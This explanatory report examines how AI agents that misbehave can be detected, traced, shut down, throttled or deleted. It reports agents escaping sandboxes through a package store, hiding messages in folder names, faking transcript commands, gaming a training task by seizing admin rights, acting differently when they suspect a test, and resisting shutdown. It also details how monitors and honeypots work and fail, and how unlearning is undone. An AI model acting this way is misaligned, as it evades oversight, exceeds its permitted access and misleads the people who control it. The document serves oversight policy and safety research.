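| 43 runs, 9 of them bad | 8.91 | 0.34 | 96% |

The middle row assumes that the second monitor is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Two monitors built from the same model might well make the same mistakes, and the second would then add less than the table shows. Filtering in stages is still the obvious remedy, and developers use it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's internal system has a second stage that removes false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. At that pace, reviewers would need about 28 weeks to read the alerts in the top row.

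Anthropic has since repeated its search on a much larger scale. The first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. They included another break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. This is the earliest known break-in by a Claude model, about three months before the April incidents, and Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

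Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing them all without AI would have been unrealistic, since a person spending five minutes on each would have needed roughly 400 working years.

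It is hard to know what such a search has missed, because nobody has a complete list of incidents to check it against. UK AISI had this problem in a study of models that cheat in tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts as lower bounds.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what people do about it. A 0.4% chance of a real break-in might justify pausing a test for an hour, but it is nowhere near enough to justify cancelling a customer's account or accusing somebody of a crime.

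### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

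There is some direct evidence that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. Testing only with the line would therefore have greatly understated how often the newer model cheated without it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

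*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits also found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

In the UK AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people, and in later replications it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the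 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Bad behaviour in a test is thus fairly informative, but good behaviour may reflect either better training or awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The same doubt affects tests of monitors. An agent that suspects it is being monitored might attempt less than it would in real work, or hide more of what it attempts, so a catch rate measured in the laboratory could be too high or too low.

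### Recognising an agent

A victim sees only logins, commands and network traffic, not the agent's reasoning. Hugging Face correctly inferred that it was dealing with an agent system because it saw many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with a control channel that kept moving itself between public services. That inference relied on the size of the attack. In the invented case of the consultancy's report, the other firm would find only one odd login and one copied file, which a person could easily be responsible for.

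Speed and volume are also weak clues that an attacker is an AI system, because ordinary attack scripts have both. A better test is to give the intruder something that only a language model would respond to. Security researchers have long used decoy servers, or *honeypots*, which look vulnerable but have no real users, so almost anyone who logs in is an intruder. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) added hidden instructions to such a server that a script would ignore and a language model might follow. They also timed the replies, since a model answers faster than a person can type.

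The decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, including eight by possible AI agents, or roughly one in a million. That was in 2024, when agents were much less capable, so the rate is not a usable estimate for 2026. The method also misses any agent that ignores planted instructions, and an attacker with a specific target has no reason to visit a random decoy. A decoy inside a network that agents are likely to explore may be more useful. OpenAI plans something similar, and lists "deception-based tripwires" among the detection tools it is adding to its research systems.

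### Tracing the agent to an operator

In *Future Crime*, Do and Selvadurai (2025) list anonymity, transnational reach and automation among the features that make cybercrime hard to investigate. All three were present in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators connected OpenAI to the break-in by comparing the two companies' evidence, which was possible partly because OpenAI was willing to help.

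An investigator who looked no further than the first name in the logs would have accused someone who was not involved. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with one another, so some of the activity would have appeared under those users' names. The agents also worked from a server that belonged to a customer of Modal.

The company that supplies a model can trace an attack more directly, because it can monitor its customers' accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage against about thirty organisations. It attributed the operation to the Chinese state and banned the accounts. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* records scepticism about these claims among security specialists. Account records are good evidence of which model did the work,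 but weaker evidence of who was behind the account. A supplier also cannot see agents that run elsewhere.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) would rather have agents identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up which system it belongs to, whether that system has safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut it down. This would supply much of the "thin" identification that Arbel and colleagues call for, if someone keeps a registry linking each identifier to a responsible person or company.

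Adoption has started with products that have a commercial reason to be recognised. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, can check it. A website can use the signature to confirm that the visitor is OpenAI's agent, but only OpenAI can look up whose task the agent is doing. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but the entries describe products, so they would not help anyone distinguish one running copy from another.

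These schemes work for agents whose operators want to comply. An agent that logs in with a stolen password looks like the password's owner, so a website has no reason to ask it for an agent's identifier. Somebody who runs published weights on a private machine controls the software around the model and can leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but they would first have to recognise it as automated. Identifiers would probably be most useful for accidents involving ordinary commercial agents, like the one in the consultancy example, where the operator is not trying to hide.

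### Tying the act to a model and a run

After OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it still had to work out which agent had done what. Its ExploitGym experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Many research runs shared one credential for Artifactory, the package store, so a login there did not show which agent had used it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

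The agents also chose their own names on the message board. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent. It was in fact two agents with the same task and similar names. The first started the board, and the second joined about ten hours later and went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Someone reading only the messages could easily have mistaken the two for one agent, or blamed the first for the second's orders.

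Transcripts are better evidence than names, because the developer's system records each run separately, but how far to trust them is disputed. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in some of the transcripts they studied. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report explains the difference, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's claims. To establish what a particular run had done, a court would need to compare the transcript with records the agent could not alter, such as network logs.

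## Switching a system off and limiting its bandwidth

Stopping an agent requires less proof than blaming it. Responders who cannot yet tell which of a thousand instances stole a password can stop all of them and read the transcripts later. But stopping an instance may not remove everything the agent left behind.

### What has to stop

Suppose the consultancy's agent prepares its market report every week. Ending today's instance stops today's report, but next Monday the software company's scheduler will start a new instance with the same instructions and passwords, so somebody also has to cancel the scheduled job.

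Stolen credentials also keep working after the instance is shut down. A password or access token works for whoever holds it, and some of the tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained in July were valid for a year. Usually only the organisation that issued a credential can revoke it, so a full shutdown may need help from several companies, including the victim.

An agent can also write an ordinary program and leave it on another machine. The add-ons that OpenAI's agents installed in Artifactory, the package store, let them run commands there at any time. Switching off the model would not have removed the add-ons, and the next agent to find them could have used them.

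An agent may keep running even after it loses access to its model. After the US order described below, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their "fallback behavior", meaning what their software does when a model is unavailable. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company may be using a model indirectly, through a supplier's product or under another name. If the software switches to a second model automatically, the agent carries on with the same task and the same tools. This helps during an outage, but it would defeat a shutdown meant to stop the agent.

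Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, which is a reason to keep the off-switch on systems that the agent cannot change.

### Hosted models and published weights

Most people use the leading American models as hosted services. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the model's weights stay on those servers. The operator can cut off all these users by refusing their requests, without needing access to their computers.

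A developer that has published a model's weights can shut down its own service and remove the download page, but it cannot switch off copies that people already have. An order to the developer would therefore not stop an agent running on one of those copies. Stopping the agent would require finding the machine or persuading its operator.

This helped Hugging Face in July, when its staff used a Chinese model on their own machines to analyse the attack. It also limits what a government can achieve by acting against hosted models. *The Wrong Lever*, a newsletter article by adakonig, argues that such action pushes users towards open weights, and cites the excitement over Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The excitement is weak evidence for this, since a strong free model would attract attention anyway.

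### The US order of 12 June 2026

The US government caused two hosted models to be switched off worldwide in June 2026. It was worried that people would get round the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks, but nobody accused the models themselves of an offence.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

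Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. At least five other companies had contacted officials, who spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

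The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, inside or outside the United States. The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but not to American users. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Its other models stayed available.

Public access to Fable 5 ended less than five hours after the letter. OpenAI needed ten days in July to shut down its research model and all the related models it could find. Anthropic's task was much easier because it only had to refuse customers' requests, not hunt for stray checkpoints or programs left on other machines. The order still allowed Anthropic's American staff to run the models, so it would have been a poor way to stop a developer's own agents from misbehaving.

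### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls restrict which goods and technologies can leave a country. Before this order, US controls on AI had mainly targeted chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one.

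The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Although the second power is tied to a list of countries, the department used it to restrict all foreign nationals, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

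It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law did not cover such access.

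The government could answer that access may give away some of the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The regulations treat giving source code, the instructions that programmers write, to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. They do not treat giving that person the finished program as one, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

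Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which powers the letter relied on. He thought the weights themselves fit export law best. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees, but ordinary users would have kept their access because the weights never leave the company's servers.

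IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order was a safety measure carried out with the wrong legal instrument, and that it singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available. That seems the most likely explanation for why a worry about hacking led to an order based on nationality. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly gives regulators the power to restrict or recall a model.

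Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case ended without a ruling, so it remains unsettled whether the department could do the same again.

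### The disputed reasons

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally block, but they disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day.

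In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This makes Amazon's concern easier to understand, but Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

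Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had chosen to show it to her, so she was not entirely independent. A Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* said that many other experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

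The government published much less of its evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Any evaluation of Amazon's findings must have been quick, since only about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the letter. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

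The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. Sacks says officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow, and the models stayed available until the letter arrived.

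Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. A couple of weeks before the order, the administration had threatened export controls because Mythos had reached a foreign company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Officials denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part in the June order. Their denial is hard to check because the law they used did not require them to publish their reasons.

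### What the shutdown cost and how it ended

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them only had to go back to an older model, after three days with Fable 5. The loss was greater for security teams, who were using the models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order.

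The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This was counterproductive, since the institute's tests could have helped establish how dangerous the models were.

Legion employed Canadian developers in Canada. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Litigants have reason to describe their losses in strong terms. No court examined the claim, because access came back eight days after Legion sued. In Europe, several politicians took the episode as proof that their countries depended too much on American companies. If a government often uses such shutdowns, its allies may buy elsewhere, which would make later shutdowns less effective.

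Access returned in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to adjust the terms if circumstances changed.

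This second letter was far more precise than the first. Mythos 5 went to organisations that Anthropic knew by name, so the government could write a list and the company could enforce it. Fable 5 was a mass-market product, so enforcing a similar list would have required checking every user's identity.

The department lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, about 18 days after it went offline. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models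 and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Vetting can reduce misuse by customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

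### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy had suspended ChatGPT three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, issued an urgent order that temporarily limited OpenAI's use of personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* links the order to a data breach, reported on 20 March, that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

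Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision that recounts the case, records that the Garante also objected to inaccurate information about people and the lack of any age check, although the service was meant for users over 13. These complaints were about how OpenAI ran the service, and the Garante did not allege that ChatGPT had committed an offence.

The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the Garante offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. The service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

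Users outside Italy kept their access throughout OpenAI's block. A website can usually estimate a visitor's country from their network address, but not their nationality. This is probably why OpenAI could limit its block to Italy but Anthropic could not limit its own to foreigners. A court or regulator that wants a narrow suspension should define it by something the operator can check, such as an account, a country or a named organisation.

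### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A developer can act much sooner than a regulator, but it has to decide how sure it must be of a problem before it pauses a system. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue although they knew that its agents were misusing Artifactory. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and a pause is the default if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

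On top of these 30 minutes, the company allows up to 30 more for the notification to go out after a monitor picks up the activity, so the whole delay could last an hour. On 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents carried out 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. At that rate they would carry out roughly 320 more in an hour. Even so, an hour is much shorter than the delay on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

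It is less certain that the rule would have stopped the agents in June, because OpenAI describes it as part of a system for alerts from its reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. If the rule had applied, the staff could hardly have called the alert false, because they had already traced the scanning to the agents. They would have had to pause the run even if they thought it harmless.

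The running time lost to the rule depends on how many runs each pause stops. The hypothetical monitor in the previous section raised about 1,410 false alerts over 141,006 runs. If each alert paused only the run in question for half an hour, the total loss would be 705 hours, or about 18 seconds per run averaged over all runs. If each alert paused a thousand runs, the loss would be a thousand times greater, and staff would soon be under pressure to ignore the rule. OpenAI is building tools that can stop runs by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders can stop more than a single instance without stopping the entire research network.

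### Limiting data

Throttling is useful when the evidence is too weak to justify a shutdown, or when a shutdown would be too disruptive. It can limit the amount of data, the number of actions, the length of a session, the places an agent can reach or the tools it can use.

A limit on outgoing data works best against theft of the weights, because the file is so large. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying it takes about 93 days. The table compares this with smaller things that might pass through the same connection. The sizes are illustrative.

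| What passes through | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 1,000 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short command | 200 bytes | 0.002 seconds | Almost none |
| A list of 1,000 passwords | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | Almost none |
| A company's code | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| A customer database | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

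When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the computing environments that held the model's weights. A thief would then have to copy the weights slowly or cause a surge in traffic that security staff could spot and block. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out. A thief with a hundred connections, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could copy a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. Compressing the model by storing each weight in half a byte would cut the copying time over a single connection from 93 days to 23, but would make the model somewhat less accurate.

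A bandwidth limit is harder to apply to a busy service, because its legitimate traffic may be larger than the weights. If 100 million people each receive ten replies a day, and each reply is 3 kilobytes of text, the service sends 3 terabytes a day, equal to three copies of the weights file. An overall limit low enough to protect the weights would shut the service down. The developer instead has to put the tight limit on the machines that store the weights and let through only what looks like ordinary replies.

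None of this does much against hacking. Commands are tiny, so they get through at once, and the stolen material mostly travels towards the agent, so a limit on what leaves the developer's network would not slow it down. Even a limit in both directions would not have protected the firm in the consultancy example. If the file with the missing figures was 1 megabyte, copying it at 1 megabit per second would have taken eight seconds. Making the copy take a day would require cutting the connection to about 93 bits per second, which is far too slow for the agent to load an ordinary web page.

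### Limiting actions and time

A limit on actions affects hacking more directly. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took about four and a half days. At one action a minute, they would have taken just over 12 days.

The extra time could have made a difference. Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, about 6,470 minutes after the first recorded action, so a limit of one action a minute would have held them to about 6,470 actions. They actually reached that number on Saturday 11 July, the day they entered the company's production systems. This comparison assumes that Hugging Face would have noticed the intrusion on the same schedule, and that the agents would have used their actions no more carefully when they had fewer. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a slow intruder is less conspicuous and a capable agent might skip its less promising experiments.

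The limit would also have had to cover all the agents together. About 700 took part in the attack, so if each were limited to one action a minute, they could have taken 17,600 actions in about 25 minutes. A victim that limits each user separately has the same problem. At the same rate per user, the agents could have used the 14 stolen Hugging Face logins to finish in about 21 hours.

Throttling does not prevent harmful acts that take only one action. A slower Claude Mythos 5 could still have put its malicious package on a public registry. Throttling also delays legitimate work. At one action a minute, a coding task of 600 actions would take at least ten hours, so few customers would accept such a limit on an agent that had done nothing wrong.

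A limit on session length is meant instead to stop a model before it drifts into behaviour that develops only after a long time. Microsoft tried this in February 2023 with Bing Chat, its search chatbot, after long conversations had led to hostile and bizarre replies. It limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, then raised the limits to six and 60 within days. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. Each new conversation started without the previous one's history.

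Agents that can leave notes for one another do not start each session entirely afresh. When many of the runs attacking Hugging Face ended at once around the start of 12 July, the attack slowed but continued, because the remaining agents could still find the plans and passwords on the message board. A limit on session length would have to be combined with a limit on what one session can pass to the next.

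### Limiting destinations and tools

OpenAI's sandbox already strictly limited which destinations the agents could connect to. The limit failed because one permitted destination, Artifactory, could itself connect to outside sites, and the agents found flaws that let them send their traffic through it.

OpenAI's repairs in early July show how hard it is to close such a route one piece at a time. The company blocked the weak points it knew about and restricted the kinds of request agents could send to Artifactory. A day after testing resumed, agents were passing messages in folder names, which the new restrictions evidently allowed.

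The company has since taken a broader approach. It is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, and high-risk runs can no longer have internet access, even through another service. If those runs need web pages, they must use saved copies. Two layers of controls enforce the limits, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of machines, so a single flaw should not be enough to escape. These limits are much more relevant to hacking than a data cap, because an agent that cannot reach a server cannot break into it at any speed. They suit tests better than ordinary work, though. The consultancy's agent needs the open web to research its report, and nobody can list in advance all the sites it might legitimately visit.

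Limiting such an agent's tools may be more practical. The software company could let it read public pages but not fill in login forms, or require a person to approve each login. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, so approval works best if the agent rarely needs to ask. OpenAI's auto-review reduces the burden by having another model check the riskier actions first.

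Instructions are an easier kind of limit to add. OpenAI tested whether agents taking ExploitGym would attack systems outside the exercise, and compared its usual research set-up with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much the instructions achieved alone. Instructions also work only if the model follows them. Removing a tool works even if the model ignores its instructions, provided that the agent cannot find another tool that does the same job.

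## Deleting a model

Throttling and shutdown both leave the weights intact, so whoever holds them can start the model again with new passwords and tools. Destroying the weights would prevent that if no copy survives. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required some companies to destroy models because of the companies' own conduct, mainly how they obtained or used people's data.

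### The FTC's orders

The FTC first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). It ordered the company to delete any algorithm that originated even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, set the pattern for later orders. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to use face recognition only if users switched it on, but had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

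The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. The company then had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. The FTC could also demand further reports and records at ten days' notice, and interview employees who agreed to talk.

There is little public evidence of compliance. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had already deleted the algorithms by the time the settlement became final. The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, asked for it. In that report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, covers the deletion in one sentence, confirming that it sent the sworn statements on time. FTC staff may have checked further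 in private.

Paravision still sells face recognition to businesses and governments. It trains its models on other images and describes the technology as among the highest-ranked in the world. The order took away what the company had gained from its users' photos, which was presumably the aim, but left it free to build the same kind of system again. An order like this would not be enough to remove a dangerous ability.

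In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over allegations that they had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022), so there may have been none to destroy.

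The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, most resembles that of a misbehaving agent, because the harm came from what the system did. Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers as a result. But the complaint was against the company, for failing to test the system's accuracy, keep out poor images or train its staff properly.

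Rite Aid settled in December 2023, and a judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) the following February. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and any models derived from them, again with a sworn statement. It also had to tell all outside recipients except government bodies to delete their copies and confirm this in writing, and it had to forward their replies to the FTC. Another clause banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The ban probably did more to prevent a repeat, since the deletion clause alone would have let Rite Aid buy a system trained on other people's photos.

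Everalbum and Rite Aid both agreed to their orders and gave up the right to challenge them, so neither case tested whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested the order, as a developer with a model worth billions of dollars probably would.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that deletion was common under the agency's former chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies such as General Motors and Amazon. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures", but said that it was still available and that a remedy has to solve the problem. The FTC's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, published the same day, did not require deletion, and neither did its $10 million settlement with Disney.

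None of these orders is a close precedent for deleting a model because it hacked someone. Their usual wording covers models built from unlawfully obtained data, so it would not cover an agent that was trained on lawful data but broke into a server. A regulator would have to argue, as in the Rite Aid case, that the company had used a harmful system without reasonable precautions. It would also have to explain why a ban on using the model would not be enough.

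### What deletion has to reach

The developer has to find every checkpoint and back-up, including those that researchers copied for their own experiments, because one missed copy is enough to run the model again. This quickly gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose there are 50 copies and the developer has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

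A sworn statement deters lying, but someone can swear in good faith that everything has been deleted and be wrong. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down, but they had missed a checkpoint.

It is also hard to decide which of a model's descendants a deletion order should cover. Descendants are made by training the original model further, so they start from its weights and may keep its habits. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing as its next release, but its later training was different. An order against the whole family might have destroyed a product that had done nothing wrong. If the order had covered only the exact weights that ran that day, close relatives with the same habits might have survived.

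Models trained on the original's outputs are even harder to identify, because they need not contain any of its weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Teachers with harmful behaviour passed some of it on in the same way, and inspecting the numbers would not have revealed a reason to delete the student. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, as they often do inside a single company.

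The owner cannot delete copies of a model that are outside its control. Rite Aid could ask everyone who had received its photos to delete them because it could identify the recipients. A developer that has published its model's weights has no list of who holds copies, and someone who stole the weights would ignore a request to delete them.

A company that deletes every copy of a model but keeps its faulty training exercises could easily train the same behaviour into its next model. In one of OpenAI's exercises, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the July model.

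### Removing one ability

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove one ability or body of knowledge from a model by retraining it, while leaving the rest intact. A developer loses the entire model if it is deleted, so unlearning is an attractive alternative if it works. However, the model may still have the ability after it stops showing it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which could not be worked out from the retraining material. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If the information had been removed, the retraining should not have improved their answers to these questions.

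Later tests gave similar results. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the leading unlearning methods, compared with the many thousands of steps it takes to train a large model.

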